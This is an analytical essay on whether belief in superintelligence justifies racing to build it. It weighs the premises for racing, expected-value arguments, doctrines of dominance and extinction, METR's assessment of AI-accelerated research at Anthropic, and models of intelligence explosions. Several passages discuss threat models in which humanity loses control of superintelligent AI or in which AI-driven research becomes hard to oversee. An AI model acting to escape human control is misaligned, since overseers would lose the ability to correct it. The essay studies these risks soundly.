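# Belief in superintelligence and the stakes of an AI race

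## The argument from superintelligence to winning the AI race

The AI race is the contest to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone else does. The main countries in the race are the United States and China. Companies do nearly all of the building, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI business in the United States, and DeepSeek and its competitors in China. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump, hosting the leaders of many of the American companies at the White House, summed up the case for winning by saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins." The Taiwanese newspaper UDN relayed the remark from Fox News in *川普：誰掌握了「超級智慧」誰就贏了 不會有第二名*. *Trump's AI game plan*, published by Mint, reported that Trump added there would be a winner and a loser, and that "you're probably not going to have a second place".

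Whether Trump's remark is true depends largely on what "superintelligence" means. Sixteen days earlier, at his golf resort in Ireland, he had told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). Hours after the White House lunch, he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The full text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one until someone replaces that definition, which is probably broad enough to include a spam filter. AI developers mean something much stronger, usually a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella,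 2026) explains. Trump may simply have swapped one word for another, but his remark has a serious chance of being true only in the developers' sense, so that is the sense worth testing.

People in this debate switch loosely between several terms for very capable AI. *Transformative AI* is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This definition concerns effects, so a system could meet it while being poor at many things people do. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Trump was predicting transformative AI when he said on the same day that the technology would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to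 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). That prediction is weaker than one of superintelligence, and it doesn't by itself imply that anyone wins the race.

### Where the ideas came from

The oldest part of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an *intelligence explosion*. He wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". His opening sentence claims that human survival depends on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent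 machine". This is an argument for building the machine quickly, but it doesn't depend on there being a rival.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added competition to the argument. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Vinge doubted that governments could prevent it with a ban. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic and military advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". People now cite this sort of reasoning as a reason to hurry, but Vinge was forecasting that bans would fail, not advising any country to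 race.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the first project to build superintelligence might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, his term for "technological and other advantages" sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". He left open whether the leading project would get one, since that depends on how far ahead it is and how fast AI improves once it nears human level. He also considered a race dangerous, because competing projects would be tempted to skimp on keeping their AI under control. Ten years later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew a much more combative conclusion from the same ideas and wrote that in the race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

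### The premises

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which argues that racing is a mistake, identifies four assumptions behind this line of thought. The first four premises below are those assumptions, reworded. The case for racing also needs the fifth, which its supporters often leave unstated.

1. AI powerful enough to decide the contest is technically feasible, and soon.
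2. Whoever controls such AI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing, or is likely to.
5. Getting there sooner is worth what it costs in safety.

The important word in premise 1 is "soon", because few governments would reorganise anything around AI of this kind if it were a century away. The label "AGI" matters much less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as AI that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, which is a stricter standard than the usual one, but they allow that any AI able to provide a decisive strategic advantage would be a plausible target of a race. They also note that a race could begin well before such systems are close.

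The argument depends on premise 2 more than on any other. The usual reasoning for it is that AGI would automate most or all labour. Large groups of AI systems would then speed up economic growth and technological progress, and perhaps improve a society's decisions too. The country with these systems would pull far ahead in wealth and technology, and convert both into military superiority. An intelligence explosion would make each step faster.

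That premise assumes two things. The winner must control the AI, because a system that nobody controls gives nobody an advantage. The winner's rivals must also lack comparable AI for as long as the winner needs to turn a technical lead into dominance. Someone could accept that superintelligence would be immensely powerful and still doubt that one country would have it alone for that long.

Premise 2 also makes this a race rather than ordinary rivalry, because it gives the competition a finishing line. Countries compete to be rich, but there is no GDP race, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use that comparison to explain why they set aside the view that AI will merely be very useful to whoever is ahead in it. Without a decisive strategic advantage, coming second is much less bad, since the other nations can at least jointly resist the leader and may catch up. Beall (2025) made a similar distinction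 in testimony to the US House of Representatives, saying that the United States was in two races with China. One is a contest for a commercial, military and geopolitical edge, which great powers have always sought, and the other is an unprecedented race toward superintelligence.

Officials and companies often speak with the urgency of a race to superintelligence but cite evidence from a commercial race. On the US government's AI website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration declares a race for "global dominance in super intelligence", yet the reward it describes is to "set the global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits". Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in March 2025 that the winner "ends up building the AI rails for the world" (Axios, *AI's global race in the dark*, 2025). These benefits are real and a government would be foolish to ignore them,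 but they come in degrees and the runner-up gets a share, so they can't support the claim that there is "no second place".

Even if the race has a finishing line, it may not be clear when someone has crossed it. A commentary from CFR, the American foreign-policy institute, points out that models grow more sophisticated in steps, so the moment at which AI became AGI might not be obvious. It defines AGI as self-improving AI that surpasses human cognitive power, which is close to what others call superintelligence. If the competitors can't agree on the goal, one of them may keep racing after the race is over, or declare victory over a rival that can still fight back.

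Premise 3 has a selfish version and a moral one. On the selfish version, a country should race because it would be worse off under another country's dominance. This is hard to dispute if premise 2 is true, because a hostile state that can overwhelm another country militarily is a grave threat to it, whatever the hostile state's politics. The most common fear is that an authoritarian state would use its dominance to entrench totalitarian control at home and abroad, perhaps permanently. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote an essay from the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that calls China winning global dominance in AI "the single greatest risk of AI".

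The moral version requires one side's victory to be much better for the whole world, not only for the people on that side. Someone might believe this of the United States because liberal democracies seem less likely to abuse such power, or because they might use it to spread democracy. That belief depends on what the winning government is like when it wins, and Axios noted in 2025 that many Americans saw their own government as increasingly authoritarian. It also depends on who inside the country holds the advantage. The winner could be a state or a company, and if a company beat its domestic competitors to superintelligence, the country's voters would not automatically share the advantage.

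Premise 4 concerns what the rival is doing, so evidence that the rival is close doesn't establish it. Experts told PolitiFact in January 2026 that China was only months behind the United States in AI, but a country in that position can still be mainly interested in putting cheap, good models into its factories. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think a race to AGI was under way, though they saw the rhetoric moving in that direction. Intentions can also change. In November 2026, Trump announced that he and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed to establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

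How much premise 4 matters depends on each side's preferences. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. In a *trust dilemma*, each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who favour racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country's outcomes rank from best to worst as racing alone, both holding back, both racing, and holding back while the other races. This ranking fits a little awkwardly with premise 4, because if racing alone is the best result, a country should race even against a rival that is standing still, and China's intentions hardly matter. A supporter who says "we'd gladly slow down if only they would" is describing a trust dilemma, perhaps without noticing, and their case depends almost entirely on the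 evidence about China's intentions.

### The cost of speed

*Racing* means giving up some safety for speed in order to build advanced AI before a rival. A developer might shorten a round of testing, or release a model while engineers still don't understand why it misbehaved. If speed didn't reduce safety, everyone would go as fast as they could. The reduction in safety is serious because it could lead to *disaster*, an outcome ruinous for all sides, above all the loss of human control over AI.

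Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a racing country as having two priorities. It avoids anything that would slow its own frontier development, and it tries to slow its competitors'. Refusing rules at home directly gives up whatever safety those rules would have provided. Restricting a rival's chip supply doesn't make the country's own models less safe, though it may well make an agreement less likely. So a government could do a great deal to stay ahead without accepting premise 5.

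Those who do accept it can argue that they give up less than it seems. Their best argument concerns *alignment*, the problem of getting AI to act as its makers or users intend. Results from weak models often fail to carry over to strong ones, so researchers may need to study the newest systems. They may also need those systems to help with the research, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have made plans in which AI does part of the alignment work. If safety research can advance only as fast as the most capable AI does, a slowdown gains little because it delays the remedy along with the danger. How far this is true is an empirical question, and it would need to be mostly true for accepting premise 5 to mean giving up little.

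Another argument for speed is that aligned AGI could cure diseases and greatly raise living standards, and that people should have those benefits sooner. This is a more optimistic version of Good's argument. It has some force, but it gives no reason to care who builds AGI first, and the benefits would have to be weighed against the risk even if there were no rivals. The possibility of an intelligence explosion does give a reason to care who is first, because a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI takes over AI research. But that acceleration would also leave less time to notice that something had gone wrong.

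### Two conclusions

People conclude from all this that the race matters more than anything else and that winning comes before caution. Speeches tend to combine the two, giving the importance of the race as the reason caution is too risky. According to UDN, US House Speaker Mike Johnson told Fox Business the day before the White House lunch that the country needed neither a pause nor hasty and excessive regulation, because it would then lose to China, though he also spoke of finding a balance.

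The importance of the race and the case for hurrying depend on different quantities. The *stakes* of the race are the difference in value between the best and worst outcomes it could bring about. The *prize* is the value of one's own safe win minus the value of a rival's safe win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country values its own safe win at 100, a rival's safe win at 40 and a disaster at −1,000. The stakes are then 1,100 and the prize is 60. The race is enormously important to that country, but nearly all of the importance comes from the disaster, which hurrying makes more likely. Now suppose the country expects a rival's victory to mean permanent tyranny, and values it at −900. The stakes are still 1,100, but the prize rises to 1,000, which makes hurrying look far more reasonable.

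A person can be right that the stakes are vast without having shown whether to hurry. That depends on the *break-even risk* (the probability of disaster at which racing and caution have the same expected value), on how much racing improves the odds of winning, and on whether the rival speeds up in response. Premises 1 to 3 are roughly enough to show that the race matters greatly, but showing that it matters more than *anything* else would also require comparing it with nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

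People can also put winning before caution without thinking the stakes are especially high. Someone who believes that disaster can't happen sees no danger in speed, so even a modest benefit is enough to justify it. Trump came close to this position in Ireland, where, as Superville and Tang reported, he said that people worried about AI were "bringing up things that won't happen".

In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for controls on chip exports to China, saying that an authoritarian government would be far less restrained if its companies caught up. In September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. These positions are compatible because a country that holds its rival back can use some of its lead to be careful, and someone who thinks the race matters greatly has more reason than most to want the lead used that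 way.

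## Deciding how transformative AI will be

The case for racing rests on the premise that AI powerful enough to decide the contest is coming soon. Many people who think AI is important expect something less dramatic. Someone who expects AI to do about as much for the world as the spreadsheet did has little reason to accept any danger to get it first. The change people expect from AI can be roughly divided into four levels.

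| Level | What the leader gains | For how long | What losing costs | Is there a finishing line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An ordinary technology that spreads slowly | Profits and exports for the firms that sell it | A few years, until competitors copy it | Some lost sales, though the loser can buy or imitate the product | No |
| 2. A general-purpose technology, like electricity | Faster growth, influence over standards, better military equipment | A decade or more, if the leader is also first to put it to wide use | Slower growth and some dependence on foreign suppliers | No |
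| 3. Automation of most cognitive work, with very fast growth | A much larger economy and much faster research, including military research | Years if catching up is hard, months if it is easy | Possibly military inferiority, with a gap that widens every year | Not an obvious one, though a big enough lead might act as one |
| 4. Superintelligence after an intelligence explosion | Possibly a decisive strategic advantage, if the leader controls the AI | Possibly for good | Possibly subjection to the winner | Yes, if the lead lasts long enough to use |

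Level 1 falls well short of transformative AI. Level 2 is borderline, since electricity drove much of the later Industrial Revolution. Level 3 is clearly transformative. AI could also be at different levels in different industries for a while, doing most of the work in software companies and very little in hospitals.

At level 2, a country can be the first to build the technology and still miss most of the benefit. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their factories around them. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, a national-security outlet, similarly argues that AI has no single threshold that gives anyone a decisive or permanent advantage, and that the economic gains go to whoever first spreads it through industry. China may well be ahead by that measure, since it accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations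 and developers have built more than 180,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen. The US military can take over a year to certify a vendor and its model, which is long enough to waste a lead of a few months at the frontier. This argument is persuasive about levels 1 and 2, but it gives much less reason to think AI will stop there, because the contributor never considers what happens if AI takes over AI research.

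Level 3 is harder to classify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that, if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". Such growth could turn small differences between countries into large ones. If two equal economies grow at 3 and 2 per cent a year, the faster one is about 5 per cent larger after five years. At 20 and 3 per cent, it is more than twice as large. But that calculation assumes that the slower country fails to automate for the whole five years. If it starts one year late and then grows just as fast, the leader stays about 17 per cent larger, which is a substantial lead but far from dominance. Growth may also be slower than the laboratories could support because, as sceptics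 cited in the paper point out, even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production.

Level 4 needs both superintelligence and an intelligence explosion. If superintelligence took thirty years to emerge from AGI, rivals would have time to adapt or build their own, and the contest would look more like level 3. Many leaders of AI companies expect a faster transition because they believe models will keep improving predictably as developers add data and computing power. If they are right, Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, superintelligence could arrive in three to five years. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* describes it as conventional wisdom that someone could win the AI arms race as early as 2030, though it argues for restraint.

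According to Rhodium Group, a research firm, no government or company in the race has a clear idea of what winning would mean. That is understandable at the lower levels, where there is nothing to win outright, but more worrying at level 4, where the leader might have to decide quickly what to do with its advantage.

### Averaging over the levels

Nobody knows which level AI will reach. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI interviewed senior national security leaders and found technical uncertainty deep enough to allow radically different, often incompatible views of the security landscape. Someone unsure of the level can still estimate how much the race matters by multiplying the prize at each level by that level's probability and adding the results.

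Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's prize for winning is 1 at level 1, 10 at level 2, 100 at level 3 and 10,000 at level 4. Suppose also that the country is rather sceptical about AI, and gives the levels probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The expected prize is:

(0.50 × 1) + (0.30 × 10) + (0.15 × 100) + (0.05 × 10,000) = 0.5 + 3 + 15 + 500 = 518.5

Level 4, the top level, supplies 96 per cent of the expected prize, although the country sees only a 5 per cent chance that AI will reach it. Someone who dismisses superintelligence in conversation but would give it a 5 per cent chance if pressed should therefore consider the stakes of the race high. If the country cuts the chance of level 4 to 1 per cent and spreads the remainder over the other levels in proportion, the expected prize falls to about 119, and level 4 still supplies 84 per cent of it. The chance has to drop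 to roughly one in 500 before the other three levels together contribute as much as level 4.

The figure of 10,000 affects the total even more, and nobody can measure it. Lowering it to 1,000 cuts the original total to 68.5, while raising it to 100,000 increases the total to 5,018.5, more than seventy times as much. By comparison, raising the chance of level 4 from 5 to 50 per cent multiplies the total by a little under ten. People argue a lot about whether superintelligence is coming, but perhaps too little about how much better it would be to win the race to it than to see a rival win.

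One can average the stakes in the same way, and the most transformative levels of AI account for even more of the result. The stakes include disaster as well as the prize for winning, and people would not lose control of the world to AI that was only as transformative as electricity. Winning is therefore most valuable at the same levels where hurrying is most dangerous, and one can't tell from the average alone which effect is larger.

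### Tiny chances of immense prizes

A calculation in which one unlikely outcome outweighs everything else is suspicious. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a case called *Pascal's mugging*. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises a fantastic reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he raises the reward until even a minuscule chance that he is honest makes handing over the wallet the better bet. This is a bad way to decide, because whoever promises the most gets what they want. A country that set its AI policy this way could be swayed by anyone who insisted that the prize at level 4 is ten million. One remedy is to ignore chances below some threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating anything less likely than one in 10,000 as impossible.

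The usual reply is that 5 per cent is far from tiny. It is the chance of rolling a particular number on a twenty-sided die. People insure their houses against much less likely events, and a government would be reckless to ignore a 5 per cent chance of subjection to a foreign power. The only evidence for the mugger's claim is also his word, whereas several of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence and are making measurable progress on the steps towards it.

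I think that reply justifies taking the race seriously, but it is a less convincing defence of hurrying, because hurrying helps only if it changes who wins. Suppose superintelligence has a 5 per cent chance of arriving, a lead would then have a one in five chance of lasting long enough to matter, and a policy of racing has a one in ten chance of changing who gets that lead. The policy then has a one in 1,000 chance of mattering. A single measure, such as exempting one model from a round of testing, might have only a one in 10,000 chance of changing the winner, so its overall chance of mattering would be one in a million. Supporters of racing can fairly answer that a government chooses a whole policy and that many small measures add up, but they still can't use the full 5 per cent to justify each shortcut.

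If they give weight to a small chance of an immense benefit, they also have to give weight to a small chance that speed leads to disaster. And there is probably a limit to how much a good outcome can be worth.

### Three doctrines

Most experts argue for one picture of the future instead of averaging over several. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts those pictures into three doctrines. Two of its four writers work at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and the other two work at the AI company Conjecture.

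People who hold the *dominance doctrine* expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage and eventually be able to disarm its opponents easily. People who hold the *extinction doctrine* expect similarly fast progress and similarly powerful superintelligence, but think humanity will lose control of it. The *replacement doctrine* is a looser collection of views, in which AI takes over some or most human work without overturning the economic and geopolitical order.

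Replacement covers roughly the first three levels, while dominance and extinction both belong to the fourth. Two people can therefore agree about how transformative AI will be and still disagree about whether to race. They can even agree about what an uncontrolled superintelligence could do. According to Amadori and colleagues, virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon also think that people could not control it without first solving the alignment problem. The dominance camp expects someone to solve it in time. So the two camps disagree mainly about progress in alignment, and evidence that AI is about to become superintelligent supports both equally.

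Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts hedge among the three doctrines. They cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic under all three. His essay about the good AI could do is an example of replacement, his case for export controls appears under dominance, and his 10 to 25 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse, appears under extinction. These positions may be consistent, since anyone who divides their belief among the levels should appear under more than one doctrine.

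The scheme doesn't cover someone who expects superintelligence to arrive, remain under control, and reach several countries at nearly the same time. That outcome is too transformative for the replacement doctrine, but no country would dominate the others.

### Eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) allows for that possibility. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They wrote the essay for *Foreign Affairs*, and Kritik Bakış (2026) reprinted it. They describe eight possible worlds, based on two possible answers to each of three questions. The first is whether AI progress will lead to superintelligence or AI will remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that its progress hits limits and its abilities stay uneven. The second is whether rivals will find breakthroughs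 hard or easy to copy. The third is whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using what others invent.

| Copying breakthroughs | China | With superintelligence | With bounded and jagged AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Racing | 1. A struggle to reach the frontier first, perhaps with a new Manhattan Project | 5. A long innovation race with lower stakes |
| Hard | Not racing | 2. The United States alone at the top, deciding how to use its lead | 6. A comfortable American lead, with time for safety |
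| Easy | Racing | 3. Proliferation everywhere, with resilience the main task | 7. A race to spread AI systems abroad |
| Easy | Not racing | 4. A brief period in which the United States is alone | 8. Competition over deployment, as with 5G |

Superintelligence raises the stakes in every world in its column, but only World 1 looks much like the contest with no second place. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman consider both countries agreeing to limit development while safety catches up, though they expect such an agreement to be fragile. In World 2, the United States could slow down on its own. In World 3, they recommend racing "defensively", because a lead would soon vanish but being behind even briefly would leave the United States exposed. In World 4, the case for holding back is somewhat stronger, though China might be racing in secret.

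Even allowing for this, most of a sceptic's expected prize can still come from the chance of a lasting superintelligent lead. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the prize of 10,000 exists only if copying is hard, that there is an even chance of this, and that superintelligence is otherwise worth 100 to the winner. The expected prize falls from 518.5 to 271, and the chance of a lasting superintelligent lead accounts for 92 per cent of it.

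Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test each policy against it, rather than average the worlds. They also advise hedging against the worst worlds, even unlikely ones, by asking which policies work in several worlds, which ones a government could reverse, and which would do harm if the base case were wrong. This approach is attractive because it avoids having to put a number on world domination. But they don't say how much a government should give up in the likely world to protect itself in an unlikely one, and I don't see how to answer that without something very like weights.

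They also suggest that, if superintelligence comes within reach, the grid might need a new axis to distinguish beneficial from dangerous superintelligence. That seems late to add it, because a government chooses how fast to develop AI before it knows which kind it will get. The dominance and extinction doctrines disagree about which kind to expect.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

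In November 2026, outsiders got their first detailed look at whether AI was speeding up AI research inside a leading company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

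The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the company's scores had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up came from AI.

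According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that these numbers could exaggerate the real improvement, because progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period and the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes more generally that benchmarks consist of self-contained tasks with clear answers, while much real work depends on other people and has goals that change along the way. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

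Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially harmful and might give competitors a roadmap for going faster.

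In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI would shorten the wait for the next. A step that took twelve months would lead to one that took six, then three, and in theory an unlimited number of steps would fit into two years. If AI instead doubled the pace of research once and the pace then stayed constant, ten years of progress would take five, but that would not be an explosion. Research gets harder as the easy ideas are used up, and experiments need time and computing power. An explosion would require better AI to speed up research more than these limits slow it down. Rendall and colleagues cite David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* as perhaps one of the strongest arguments that this won't happen.

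METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times. It also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant, with some signs of more independent work to come. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is gloomier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. Extending one company's curve after a single unusual year is a shaky method, as he partly concedes. His better evidence is that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

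Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that a company can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, and Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, is close to that. The second is to observe or expect progress at double the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must look likely, so the second way is close to a description of how an intelligence explosion would begin.

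Anthropic based its decision on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The filing doesn't specify which models, how much acceleration or when. In August the company had put the acceleration at less than double. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the company's figures, though the margins of error are so wide that the difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

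Anthropic has an interest in describing AI as transformative. It was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reported that its draft prospectus predicted a bigger economic change than industrialisation, electricity and the internet had brought. But exaggerating in a securities filing is risky, and Anthropic also warned in the draft that AI-driven research could become difficult for anyone at the company to understand and control.

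METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings don't show that the whole field is accelerating. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher model, which it aims to have by March 2028. That plan is weak evidence about how fast OpenAI's research is going now.

### From the laboratory to the economy

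AI research could speed up enormously without the rest of the world changing at the same pace. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its usual name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that people have to turn an invention into useful products and then change their jobs, organisations and laws to make use of them. These steps take time, and they argue that better models don't remove the delays. A technology can be normal in this sense and still be important, as electricity was.

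This is roughly a level 2 view of AI's effects. The delays may matter much less inside AI research, depending on how much of that research consists of tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as making a training run more efficient, rather than judgments such as which idea deserves a year of work. If the verifiable tasks are enough to keep progress accelerating, a laboratory could reach superintelligence while most offices were still learning to use the previous year's models. Slow adoption would then protect ordinary businesses from upheaval for a time, but it wouldn't protect a rival state, because a government seeking military dominance needs to adopt AI in only a few places. The normal-technology view is therefore a much better guide to economic growth than to whether someone could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

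A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, summarised by Rendall and colleagues, gives some idea of how seriously the field takes the higher levels. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after that. These answers are sensitive to wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to automate every occupation fully, which sounds nearly the same, the 50 per cent date was 2116, 69 years later. The survey is also old by the standards of this field, and Rendall and colleagues note that estimates of when AGI will arrive have quickly moved earlier.

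This evidence doesn't give a probability for level 4, and any precise figure is a guess. But a figure as low as one in 500 is hard to justify when a leading developer expects AI to help double its rate of progress and many researchers expect an enormous acceleration once AI outperforms people. A few per cent seems the least a well-informed sceptic should allow. If the prize is anywhere near 10,000, that is enough to make the race one of the most important contests there is. Whether the prize is that large depends on how long the winner would stay ahead.

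## Checking whether the winner's lead would last

A lead of a few months in AI can become dominance only if four things happen. AI has to speed up AI research. That has to widen the capability gap between the leader and its rivals. The leader then has to turn the gap into economic and military power, and use that power before anyone catches up.

METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the speed-up has begun. To see how it affects a lead, suppose an American laboratory gets AI that makes its research run ten times faster, and a Chinese laboratory gets equally good AI six months later. In those six months, the American laboratory makes five years of progress at the old pace. Once the Chinese laboratory has the same speed-up, it stops falling further behind and reaches each American advance six months later. If Chinese spies copy the AI after one month instead, the lead is only ten months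 of progress at the old pace.

| Time until the rival gets the same speed-up | Worth at 2 times the old pace | At 10 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 20 months | 5 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 20 years | 60 years |

A lead measured in months therefore means little unless we also know how much faster the leader's research is going and how soon the rival's research will reach the same speed.

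### Whether gaps widen or close

Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them six months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles ten times a year, the leader is 32 times as capable. If both developers then reach the same ceiling, the follower gets there six months later and the gap disappears.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord works out which of these shapes an intelligence explosion might have. In a common kind of model, capability A grows at a rate of kAʳ, where k is a constant. When r is greater than 1, capability becomes infinite on a definite date, and a rival even a week behind on that date would be infinitely less capable. But Ord points out that such equations treat improvement as continuous, while real improvement comes in rounds, with each AI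 taking time to help build the next. A finite number of rounds can't add an infinite amount, however much each one adds. Capability could become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds kept getting shorter fast enough, as in the earlier example where each step took half as long as the last.

Ord thinks that very unlikely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train a model takes months. Rewriting the software around a model can take seconds, but the gains from that alone probably run out quickly. If every useful round takes at least a month, a rival six months behind is at most about six rounds behind. Six rounds would make the leader 64 times as capable as the rival if each round doubles capability, but less than twice as capable if each round adds 10 per cent.

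Ord describes a plausible course in which AI shortens the rounds of development until they can't get any shorter, progress continues at a fast but steady rate, and capability finally levels off. He models one developer, not a race, but for a race this fairly clearly means that a lead would widen while the rounds were getting shorter, hold steady while progress was steady, and shrink as the leader levelled off. The leader would have to act before its lead shrank. It might also level off early because of a limitation in the AI it started with, and then a follower with a better design could overtake it.

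The gap could be enormous in the meantime. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) cite Ryan Greenblatt's guess at the effect of a million-fold improvement in AI software. A company that began with 30,000 AI researchers, each as good as a top expert and thinking at 30 times human speed, could end up with 30 million superintelligent ones thinking at 120 times human speed. Davidson and Houlden call their model extremely basic and put little faith in its specific numbers.

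Economic growth could also widen a lead. If AI and robots can do all the work, a country can invest its output in more workers, which produce more output, and the larger economy may grow faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with an equation in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If two economies start at 60 and 40 and follow this equation, the smaller reaches only 100 by the time the larger reaches 600, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 becomes 6 to 1. When the larger economy reaches 6,000, it produces 98 per cent of their combined output.

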